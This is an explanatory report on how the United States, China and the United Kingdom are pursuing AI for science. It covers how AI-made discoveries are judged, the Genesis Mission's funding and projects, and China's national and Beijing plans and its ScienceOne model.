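# The race among the United States, China and the United Kingdom to build AI that makes new science and mathematics

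## What counts as a discovery made by AI?

State programmes, companies and laboratories in the United States, China and the United Kingdom are competing to use artificial intelligence to find new theorems, new compounds (medicines, alloys, battery materials) and new theories that explain what nobody could explain before. The field is usually called AI for science, or AI4S in Chinese sources, and it covers any use of AI in research, from reading papers to proposing and testing hypotheses. Governments care partly because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves civilian ends but can also serve military or harmful ones, such as using the chemistry that finds medicines to find poisons.

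A headline such as "AI discovers X" doesn't establish whether X is a discovery or how much of the work the AI did. These are separate questions, because an AI can do all of the work on a worthless result or a narrow part of the work on one that wins a Nobel Prize.

### Is it new, is it correct, does it matter?

A result counts as a discovery if it is new, correct and important. Mathematics shows most clearly how many answers can fail to meet these criteria. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia is an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. One part writes a proof, another checks it for errors and a third revises it.

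*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports all the results, including the failures. Aletheia produced 212 answers, and mathematicians could firmly grade 200 of them. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 relied on a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Of the remaining 13, nine already had solutions in the literature. Four were new, though two of these were only partial solutions, and the team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. These results come from a November 2025 model and are long out of date, but anyone assessing a newer claim has to go through the same steps.

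Referees can check that a proof is correct by reading it, which typically takes more than a year. Alternatively, someone can write a formal proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is the most widely used language and checker for this in current mathematics. A formal proof settles whether the argument is valid, but not whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean or, as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, whether the result is new. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. Critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one, according to Liu (2026) in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

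Novelty is also hard to establish, because nobody can prove that an earlier solution does not exist. After an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum member called KoishiChan, who had previously found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore says only that no one has found prior literature. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that OpenAI's model located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database had not marked as known. Finding existing solutions is useful because it stops people from wasting months on solved problems, but it is not discovery. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution.

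The few people who work in an area are the ones to judge whether a theorem in it matters. Feng and colleagues proposed rating results on levels from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, and tied "major advance" to the top five mathematics journals. In March 2026 they knew of no autonomous result that came close to that standard. Two months later, a model that OpenAI uses internally and has not released to the public disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five. A conjecture's fame is a poor guide to how much a result about it matters. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture for three or more dimensions, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional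 case, which is still open.

No software can verify a new compound the way Lean verifies a proof. Somebody has to make the compound, measure it and get the same result again, preferably in another laboratory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, insists on another laboratory, which is sensible because a second run on the same robots may repeat the first run's mistake. Chemists check novelty by searching databases, journals and patents for an earlier report of the substance. Importance depends mostly on whether the compound proves useful, which can take years to learn, since a molecule that binds to its target in a dish may still fail as a medicine.

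Theories are the hardest to judge. In *AI-Driven Creation of a New Paradigm for Scientific Research*, the mathematician E Weinan of Peking University contrasts Kepler with Newton (E, 2024). In his account, Kepler found the three laws of planetary motion by spotting patterns in data but did not know why they held. Newton supplied principles from which all three laws follow, and these principles also worked on many other problems. A correct theory makes predictions that observation confirms, ideally ones on which rival theories disagree. Restating a known law in unfamiliar notation does not make a new theory. BACON, a program from the 1980s, fitted equations to numerical data by looking for constant ratios and products. It recovered forms of scientific laws that were correct and important but already well known.

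A theory matters if it helps people understand something. In *A panel discussion on AI for science* (Zhao, 2024), the materials scientist David Srolovitz said that he used to think of the AI approach as "anti-scientific" because it was often about getting answers rather than understanding. He had since changed his mind because he thought a large stock of trustworthy answers gives theorists hints about where to look. He may be right, but someone still has to use those hints to develop a theory.

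### How much of it did the AI do?

The contribution of the AI can be anything from a calculation to a research programme. Four steps cover most cases:

1. The AI predicted an answer within a problem that humans had set.
2. It searched a space that humans had defined.
3. It solved an open problem under human guidance.
4. It chose the problem itself.

A self-driving laboratory is a good example of search. AI chooses experiments, robots run them, and AI uses the results to choose the next ones, but people have fixed in advance which ingredients and settings it can try and what counts as a good outcome. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works similarly. A model proposes constructions and a program scores them.

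The line between searching and solving is blurry, but it has become clearer. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* stated that there was still no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except by computational search through a predetermined space. The unit distance result a month later does not fit that exception, because the model answered a question in plane geometry with a construction from algebraic number theory, and no one had given it a list of candidates to try.

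The category "under guidance" covers a wide range of work. For one paper in arithmetic geometry, a human typed in three questions and Aletheia returned three complete solutions, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had raised the problem. For another, on systems of interacting particles, Aletheia supplied the strategy and two human authors worked out the proof. Feng and colleagues call the geometry paper essentially autonomous and the particle paper a collaboration. People had asked the question in both cases, and "autonomous" here means that Aletheia had no essential help after that. The largest result so far also belongs in this category. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

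Sources disagree about whether any AI system has really chosen its own problem. A survey from August 2025, *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), put several at its highest level, at which an AI can run the whole cycle of discovery independently. One was Robin, which had proposed a new use for an existing drug. King rates Robin lower because it has no fully automated way to carry out its experiments, and he adds that most such systems still depend on objectives that people define. The position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly describes these systems as useful collaborators while humans keep at least part of the job, whether specifying the problem, doing the laboratory work or interpreting the results. King's rating seems more accurate. His own group built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested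 them itself as early as 2009, and he still describes its domain as narrow and highly structured.

A system's autonomy does not measure the merit of its work. King points out that a very autonomous system may produce trivial work. Aletheia's makers, for example, rate its answer to Erdős problem 652 as essentially autonomous but of negligible novelty. AlphaFold, by contrast, produced important work with little autonomy.

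### AlphaFold, and what it does not explain

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts this shape, known as the native structure, from the sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes two earlier approaches. One was to simulate the physical forces, which proved intractable even for proteins of moderate size. The other was to infer the shape from evolutionary relatives and from structures that laboratories had already solved. AlphaFold2 made its advance by combining evolutionary data with deep learning.

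The evidence that AlphaFold2 works came from CASP, a contest that has tested methods of predicting protein structure against experiment every two years since 1994, under double-blind conditions. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors, found many of AlphaFold2's models almost indistinguishable from the experimental structures. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind "for protein structure prediction" and the other half to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. The Academy explained the award to Hassabis and Jumper by saying that researchers had been attempting such predictions since the 1970s, that AlphaFold2 had now predicted structures for virtually all of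 the 200 million proteins researchers had identified, and that more than two million people had used it.

AlphaFold2's output was new, correct and important, but the system is still at the lowest level of the scale because people set the problem, fixed the form of the input and output, selected the training data and defined success.

AlphaFold2 also did not explain how proteins fold, although news reports often say that it solved "protein folding". *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* calls that phrase a misnomer for structure prediction. As a protein folds, its chain passes through a series of intermediate shapes, often within microseconds to seconds, and errors in this process can lead to diseases such as Alzheimer's or Parkinson's. AlphaFold2 predicts only the final shape. In *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding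 dynamics*, Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026) found that it did not do well at predicting the intermediate shapes of proteins that fold while the cell is still building them. An earlier study of eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold2, had found the same for proteins that fold after the chain is complete.

AlphaFold2 has had little chance to learn how proteins fold, because there is hardly any data on the intermediate stages. Wells and colleagues could find only six experimental studies that give three-dimensional structures of intermediates, each of a single protein. This scarcity limits any system that learns from data. E calls AlphaFold2 purely data-driven, and in his terms it is a superb example of Kepler's approach, which finds patterns in data. Nobody has yet explained protein folding from underlying principles, as Newton did for the motion of the planets.

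### Who is competing

Ministries and agencies write the plans and pay for part of the work: the Department of Energy in the United States, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation in China, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in Britain. Britain also has Sovereign AI, a government body and fund that gives money and computing power to British AI companies. National laboratories and academies hold much of the equipment. The Department of Energy has 17 laboratories, with supercomputers and large scientific datasets. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads work on ScienceOne (Panshi in Chinese), a scientific foundation model. This is a large model trained mainly on scientific data, such as structures, simulations or measurements, that can be adapted to many research tasks.

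AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Universities mostly cannot afford to. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, says he and his colleagues work on open-source agents that run on the companies' models partly because training is so expensive. Srolovitz compared large models to a particle collider, which scientists learn to use because no research group tries to build its own. Start-ups have narrower roles. China's DP Technology makes AI tools for simulating atoms, and American firms are building autonomous laboratories, into which private investors had put about $1 billion by late 2025, according to *AI for Science*, from the newsletter Republic of Science.

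These actors are hard to assign to single countries. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists Hassabis and Jumper at Google DeepMind in London. Republic of Science credits AlphaFold to an American company, since Alphabet owns DeepMind. It also stresses that the system depended on an open archive of protein structures built over decades with public science funding.

### From a phrase to national programmes

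Scientists were using AI decades before the phrase "AI for Science" appeared in 2018. DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s, worked out molecular structures from chemical measurements. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) and NYU Shanghai's *AI for Science* both credit the phrase to E Weinan, while Peking University credits both E and his fellow academician Tang Chao. E's team also launched DeepModeling, an open-source platform for physical modelling with AI, in 2018. The AI for Science Institute opened in Beijing in September 2021 with support from the city government, and E describes it as the first research institution in the world devoted to the subject. The Chinese science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation followed with a national research initiative in March 2023.

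All three governments made AI for science a national priority in 2025. China issued AI Plus, a state policy of applying AI in six domains, including science and technology. In November the United Kingdom published an AI for Science strategy backed by £137 million. A few days later President Trump signed the order that began the Genesis Mission, the US federal programme for AI in science led by the Department of Energy. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted at the time that the order came without a defined budget.

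## What is the United States trying to achieve?

The federal government wants AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. President Trump set that goal on 24 November 2025 in the executive order that began the Genesis Mission. American companies run their own programmes to make discoveries with AI. They also build the strongest models, so the government depends on them for much of what the mission needs.

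### What doubling would mean

According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the mission aims to "double America's R&D output". In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Darío Gil, who directs the mission as the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of research spending. These goals differ because a government could double output by doubling the budget, without getting more research from each dollar. Doubling productivity in ten years would require growth of about 7% a year, but officials have not settled what they would count. "Output" could mean papers, patents, working medicines or something else. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists how to define and track research output among the questions still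 to be resolved, and until that is settled nobody can tell whether the mission is on course.

CSIS gives two reasons for the ambition. China is matching or overtaking the United States in some fields, and research around the world seems to be getting less productive, since the number of researchers and their spending have risen faster than the number of breakthroughs. People disagree about the cause of this second problem. AI could help a lot if the easy discoveries are gone, because it can search far more possibilities than people can. It would probably help less if the cause is that universities keep scientists inside narrow disciplines.

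The Department of Energy is a reasonable home for the mission. Its Office of Science funds more physical science than any other American body and builds big facilities, from x-ray sources to particle accelerators, as the journalist Adrian Cho notes. The department also has the 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers. The mission includes military work because the department also looks after the country's nuclear weapons, through its National Nuclear Security Administration.

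### How the platform is supposed to work

The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect computing power, scientific data, models, agents and automated laboratories.

The White House plans a closed loop for designing new materials, in which AI picks the candidates and robots make and test them. Suppose a team wants an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor. A supercomputer trains a scientific foundation model on existing measurements of how metals behave under heat and radiation, so that the model can predict an alloy's properties from its composition. An agent uses the model to sort through thousands of candidates, runs detailed simulations of the promising ones and picks a few for the robots to make and test. The new measurements go into the dataset for the next round of training.

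A single self-driving laboratory already works this way on a small scale. The platform would also let teams share data, so a measurement made in Illinois could improve a model that a team in Tennessee is using.

Sharing is also likely to be the hardest part. CSIS notes that the department's laboratories operate on different networks, that visiting university researchers usually store their results on university systems, and that companies keep their data to themselves. Connecting all this takes software, legal agreements and trust, which a president cannot mandate. A year later, Gil said that a "huge amount of effort" was still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

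Computing and models have moved faster. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, received $30 million of it for a consortium that builds scientific models. The department has also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in less than a year.

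Trump's order gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate a first working version of the platform. The department has since unveiled it. Research teams that win Genesis awards are to get access to software for building agents and the companies' models, as well as time on the supercomputers.

### The challenges and the projects

The department began with a list of 26 "National Science and Technology Challenges" and has since expanded it to 33. Of the 18 the White House described in July 2026, only five were listed under discovery. Those five include building autonomous laboratories and searching more than 150 petabytes of NASA's space data for things astronomers have missed. Others concern the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid, and designing parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

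In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for projects on 21 of the original 26 challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as for any comparable call it had made, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2026). In July it chose 278 of them, about one in 18.

Universities lead 168 of the selected Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies take part far more often than they lead, making up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. Selection does not guarantee funding, because the department still has to negotiate each award and can withdraw a selection for any reason.

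Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post from a company that sells help with grant applications, puts Phase I awards at $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and Phase II awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department's own figures are consistent with the Phase II range. In October 2026 it announced 12 more Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, which helped bring the total to 297 projects.

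Four of the projects show how different the work is:

- **GridFM 2.0**, which Brookhaven National Laboratory leads, is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours. That is more than 11,000 a second. Planners could use it to see how a new power line or a failed one would affect the rest of the network.
- **Prometheus** brings together 32 partners under Idaho National Laboratory to apply AI to nuclear power, from designing and licensing plants to building and running them. It matches the description of the largest award from July, a nuclear project worth $60 million over three years.
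- **A digital twin of SPARC.** SPARC is a demonstration fusion device belonging to the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. A digital twin is a detailed computer model of a real machine, and the company wants to use this one to simulate how SPARC runs and improve its operation.
- **A larger library of RNA structures.** RNA is a relative of DNA that carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in the cell. The University of California San Diego plans to enlarge the database of known RNA structures fivefold so that models can learn from it.

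The last two come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general, not a claim about how clever it is.)

The RNA project may be the most valuable of the four for science. RNA models have had far less data to learn from than AlphaFold2 had for proteins. GridFM and the SPARC twin are closer to engineering, where AI gives faster answers to questions people already know how to ask. A few projects address basic theory. One, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, will combine AI with supercomputer calculations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds together the particles inside protons and neutrons.

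The department also wants models that outsiders can use. Its web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which it keeps updating, lists the launch of a Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026. The initiative began with a call for applications. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computers and adapt it, whereas the leading companies offer their best models only as a service. A scientist who wants to repeat an analysis in five years needs the same model, and a company may have withdrawn it by then.

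### What the $5 billion includes

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis. The total covers research awards, funding calls, datasets and the use of research facilities at more than 15 agencies, and is not a new fund. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He said at the same hearing that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027.

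*The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports some of the funding. The Department of Defense said it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet passed. NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million "over the next few years", and the Department of Energy was putting more than $250 million into the research awards. Together these amounts come to less than $2 billion.

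Other commitments are even vaguer. NASA wrote that it "is exploring" how its missions, data and expertise could support the challenges. This may well lead to something useful, but it doesn't commit NASA to spending anything. The $5 billion is best read as the amount of existing work the agencies intend to direct towards AI.

### What the companies contribute and what they want

More than two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025, though some had only expressed interest. Others had signed memorandums of understanding or already had projects with the national laboratories, according to Invezz's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft among firms joining Trump's Genesis Mission* (2025).

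Partners had pledged over $800 million to the Genesis Mission by July 2026. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported three times as much in October, and by late November the figure was $2.5 billion. By then the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and others take part, had grown to about 70 organisations.

Much of this is computing time, access to models and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge for use) rather than cash. Google's $40 million, for example, came in tokens and cloud credits. Such gifts probably cost the giver less than their list price, though a researcher who needs computing time gets the full benefit. Companies also hope the work will bring them revenue later, according to *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). A scientist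 who has built a project around one company's model has good reason to keep paying for it.

The leading AI companies worked with the laboratories before Genesis. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. That summer Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave about 10,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude. In December 2025 Google offered scientists at all 17 laboratories its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses.

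They also run science programmes outside government. OpenAI set up OpenAI for Science in 2025 to work with academic researchers. Its experiments with GPT-5 turned up forgotten solutions to Erdős problems. Anthropic began giving selected researchers free use of its models the same year, with an emphasis on biology. Google DeepMind has the longest record of the three and builds specialised systems such as AlphaFold as well as general models. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied more on general models, which have turned out to be very good at mathematics.

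A general model cannot determine by reasoning alone whether a new material conducts electricity, so several start-ups are building self-driving laboratories to run the experiments. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, raised $300 million in 2025 to build them for new materials. Lila Sciences is building them for biology, chemistry and materials, and Radical AI concentrates on materials such as alloys for extreme conditions. Investors are attracted partly by the data these laboratories produce. Published papers mostly report what worked, but a robot also records every failure, and a model can learn from both.

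### A separate programme for mathematics

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, started a mathematics programme called expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) in 2025. DARPA wants an AI "co-author" that can speed up progress in pure mathematics.

The programme concentrates on two skills. One is breaking a hard problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, that are easier to prove and may be useful elsewhere. The other is translating between ordinary mathematical prose and formal languages such as Lean. The skills complement each other because a mathematician can more readily trust a long chain of lemmas if a computer has checked each one.

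Some of this has happened sooner than DARPA could have expected. Company models have since proved major theorems and written formal proofs of them. If anything, this makes DARPA's interest in reusable lemmas more important, because a proof many thousands of lines long does little to help with the next problem if nobody can learn from it.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Because Trump's order came without new funding, CSIS warned early on that the department would have to redeploy existing resources, so some research programmes would lose money to the platform and some scientists would lose computer time to others. Cho reported fears that the department would carve new offices out of the Office of Science and let the rest shrink. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer told him. AIP later wrote that the department had announced no plans to move Office of Science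 programmes into the new offices.

The president's budget request for 2027 gave the critics more evidence. The Office of Management and Budget described a $1.2 billion commitment to AI across the Department of Energy, whose total budget would rise by nearly 10%. But the department's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* shows that its Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, or 13%, and names AI and Genesis as a primary focus for the remaining money. AIP found that basic energy sciences, the division for materials, chemistry and the big x-ray facilities, would lose 20% of its funding, and high energy physics and nuclear physics would lose 9% each.

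A cut to basic energy sciences could hurt Genesis. AI models for materials need measurements to learn from, and this division pays for many of the people and machines that produce those measurements.

Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He told Wilkinson the same month that the mission itself is "limited by funding".

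He has a point about the 2027 cuts, which are only a request. Congress has kept the department at 2026 spending levels with a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. But the critics have a point about the first year. The Office of Science received about $8.2 billion for 2026, roughly what it had when Genesis began, and the department paid for the July awards out of its own budget. A new programme inside a flat budget leaves less for other work, even if no physicist lost a grant to it and some of the money came from other parts of the department.

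The trouble at the NSF is larger, but its connection to Genesis is less clear. Over the past year, the foundation withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That does not mean the money went to Genesis, but it is awkward for the administration to count the NSF's contributions towards the $5 billion while the foundation withholds money for other research. When members of the House science committee asked Kratsios in July about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants, he said he did not know the details.

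Views of Genesis in Congress have not simply followed party lines. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, yet both rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's office of AI and quantum computing, though they did not reject the mission itself. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil says he has been giving briefings and demonstrations to members of both parties, and that he has "no bigger priority" than Congress.

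*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, sensibly argues that Congress should require concrete goals and then support the mission. If a goal set a date for a particular fusion machine to reach a particular output, Congress could judge whether the money was producing results, whereas "accelerate fusion energy" is hard to check.

### What exists after one year

The department's summary of the first year lists 297 research projects, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and the Lux supercomputer. These are means of making discoveries, and the department can fairly claim to have assembled them quickly. A year is too short to judge much else, especially since the project teams had been working for only a few months.

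The larger goals are years away. Gil wants quantum computers that can correct their own errors by 2028. Today's machines make too many errors for most scientific uses, and the department began a $215 million effort in September 2026 to reduce those errors. Gil also expects commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and wants to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade. For the training, the department has announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

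Most of the national network of autonomous laboratories has also yet to be built. In June 2026 the department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research partnership whose first project is to develop laboratories run by AI and robots, the Potomac Officers Club reported. The nine-month domestic projects chosen in July 2026 cannot finish before the spring of 2027, and the larger ones have three years to run.

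## What is China trying to achieve?

China's leaders want the country to become a science and technology power by 2035, and they want AI to speed up the research that would get it there. China is using much the same tools as the Genesis Mission: scientific models, shared data and self-driving laboratories. It organises the work differently, with the central government setting a direction and academies, provinces and cities then writing their own plans. State institutions also build many of the scientific models, whereas the US government relies on private companies for the strongest ones.

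### The policy from 2023 to 2026

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation, which both fund research, launched China's first national programme in AI for science in March 2023. Ministry officials called the field "a new frontier of the global AI sector". The foundation was interested in proposals for basic algorithms that scientific models could use. Goodrich says the ministry's leadership helps research institutes share in AI resources held mostly by technology companies. In 2024 two other ministries and the National Data Administration planned a national data centre in Beijing for new materials.

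AI Plus made science part of a much larger policy. The State Council (2025), China's central government, published its "opinions" on AI Plus on 26 August 2025. The name sounds mild, but the document tells ministries and provincial governments what to do. Science and technology comes first among its six domains, and the orders fall into three parts:

- **"From zero to one"** means making major discoveries. Officials are to promote large scientific models, add AI to big research facilities and build open, shared datasets.
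- **"From 1 to N"** means turning discoveries into products, for example in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G.
- **Philosophy and the social sciences** are to find new ways for people and computers to work together, and to study how AI affects human judgement and ethics.

The policy sets numerical targets for adoption but none for science. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of the newest smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

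The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, repeats the orders for science in a short box and adds life sciences, new materials and new energy to the fields that should work with AI. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, calls for national spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year. Over five years that would raise spending by at least 40% after inflation. However, the plan lists this target as "anticipatory", unlike "binding" ones such as the cut in carbon emissions per unit of GDP. The share going to basic research should also rise markedly, but the plan gives no figure.

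Outside experts disagree about how much to read into the plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and concludes that AI has moved from a side issue to a key part of the government's ambitions. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at a Georgetown University research centre, calls the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". He says "from 1 to N" matters so much to Beijing because, compared with the United States, China makes far more of its scientific breakthroughs in state universities and institutes and far fewer in companies that could sell the results.

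Xi Jinping told China's leading scientists on 8 July 2026 to "advance the empowerment of scientific research through AI", according to the translation in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily. That was a single clause in a long speech, and he spent much longer on what is wrong with Chinese science. China spent 2.8% of its GDP on research and development in 2025, passing the average of the OECD's mostly rich members for the first time, but Xi said that some of the money was wasted or paid for the same work twice, and that some fields lacked original ideas. A similar worry lies behind the American goal of doubling research productivity, though Xi set no numerical target.

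The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research institutes across the country, published its own five-year plan on 28 September. The plan has a separate chapter on AI, according to *Chinese Academy of Sciences Releases Its 15th Five-Year Plan* (Lu Chengkuan, 2026) in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The academy will treat ScienceOne, "AI scientist" systems, collections of scientific text and scientific data centres as research infrastructure. Its six goals for 2030 are broad, such as "major progress" in seizing the high ground of science and technology.

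The most unusual part is Smart CAS, a Chinese Academy of Sciences project to build one platform for allocating resources and directing research across all the academy's institutes, with a constantly updated "capability map" of who can do what. The platform could be very useful for assembling a team to work on fusion, but it is less clear how it would help identify a junior researcher's strange idea as worth funding.

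### How the policy reaches laboratories

Local governments turn central policy into instructions for particular universities and institutes, and sometimes raise the targets. Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people, did both in its *Action Plan for Promoting "AI Plus"* (2025). The plan, issued by the General Office of the Chongqing Municipal Government, calls for adoption of devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% by 2027. It also directs the city's universities and institutes to explore AI in materials, life sciences and energy.

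Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, had its own scheme for AI in research by 8 June 2026 (Lu Shaocong, 2026, *Guangdong Issues Provincial Scheme for AI in Research*). The city of Beijing followed on 30 June with a plan for 2026 to 2028, which its Communist Party committee issued through a group that oversees education, science and talent.

The Beijing plan has 18 tasks and centres on self-driving laboratories. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) describes a loop between "dry" laboratories, which run computations, and "wet" ones, which handle real substances. The city will write standards for these laboratories, grade them and fund them. It has picked six fields to show results in: high energy physics, materials, healthcare, life sciences, quantum technology,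 and crop and animal breeding.

The plan divides its work on models into three levels. The lowest is basic theory, such as how to build the laws of physics into a neural network. The middle level is general scientific models that many disciplines can use, and the highest is specialised models for single fields. The levels depend on shared data, so the city also plans data centres and standard formats that would let one institute reuse another's measurements.

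Beijing's goal for 2028 is to achieve major original breakthroughs and become a global hub for AI in science, according to *Beijing Releases Plan for AI-Empowered Scientific Research* (Hua, 2026). The hub goal is too vague to verify with certainty. An earlier draft, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *Action Plan for High-Quality Development of AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2025–2027)*, was easier to check because it proposed serving at least 100 organisations and producing more than eight model applications in at least four fields. A city official told Hua that the next step is to turn the new plan into a list of tasks. Numerical targets may return in that list.

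That report includes only favourable reactions to the Beijing plan. One is from E Weinan, who says the plan will be an example for the whole country. He is well placed to judge, but he also chairs the academic committee of the AI for Science Institute, which opened with the city's support.

Computing is part of the same effort. Goodrich reports that Sugon, a hardware maker with close ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a very large AI-for-science computing cluster in Zhengzhou, in central China. The announcement probably came in April 2026, two months before his article was published. The article gives the date as April 2016, but that must be a mistake, because he also says nobody used the term "AI for Science" until 2018.

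### How ScienceOne works

The Chinese Academy of Sciences built ScienceOne because its institutes were each making their own models, and these models could not help with questions that cross disciplines. Six institutes and more than 200 people worked on the first version, which the academy launched in July 2025. Slides from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) show how it joined general models to specialised ones.

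General language models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, read the request and plan the work. The academy's specialised models process data that language models handle badly, such as the airflow around an object, the structure of a molecule, or a spectrum (the pattern of signals that reveals what a substance is made of). The system can also use outside models such as AlphaFold. A component called S1-ToolChain splits a job into steps and chooses a tool for each. Science & Technology Review's *AI + Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the system draws on 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers and more than 300 tools.

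In one example from the slides, researchers want to know how a mutation causes an inherited muscle disease. ScienceOne searches databases for proteins that interact with the affected one and picks likely partners. It models how the proteins fit together, retrieves papers that connect the mutation to the disease, and analyses which genes behave differently. Biologists then test the proposed explanation in a wet laboratory. In another example, standard software takes five hours to calculate the forces of air on a high-speed train, and the academy says its model takes seconds.

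Adding all this science to a general model did not make it much better at scientific tests. The academy reported that the best version of ScienceOne's base model averaged 72.3 across these tests, compared with 71.1 for DeepSeek-R1. The first version was useful mostly because it was connected to data and tools.

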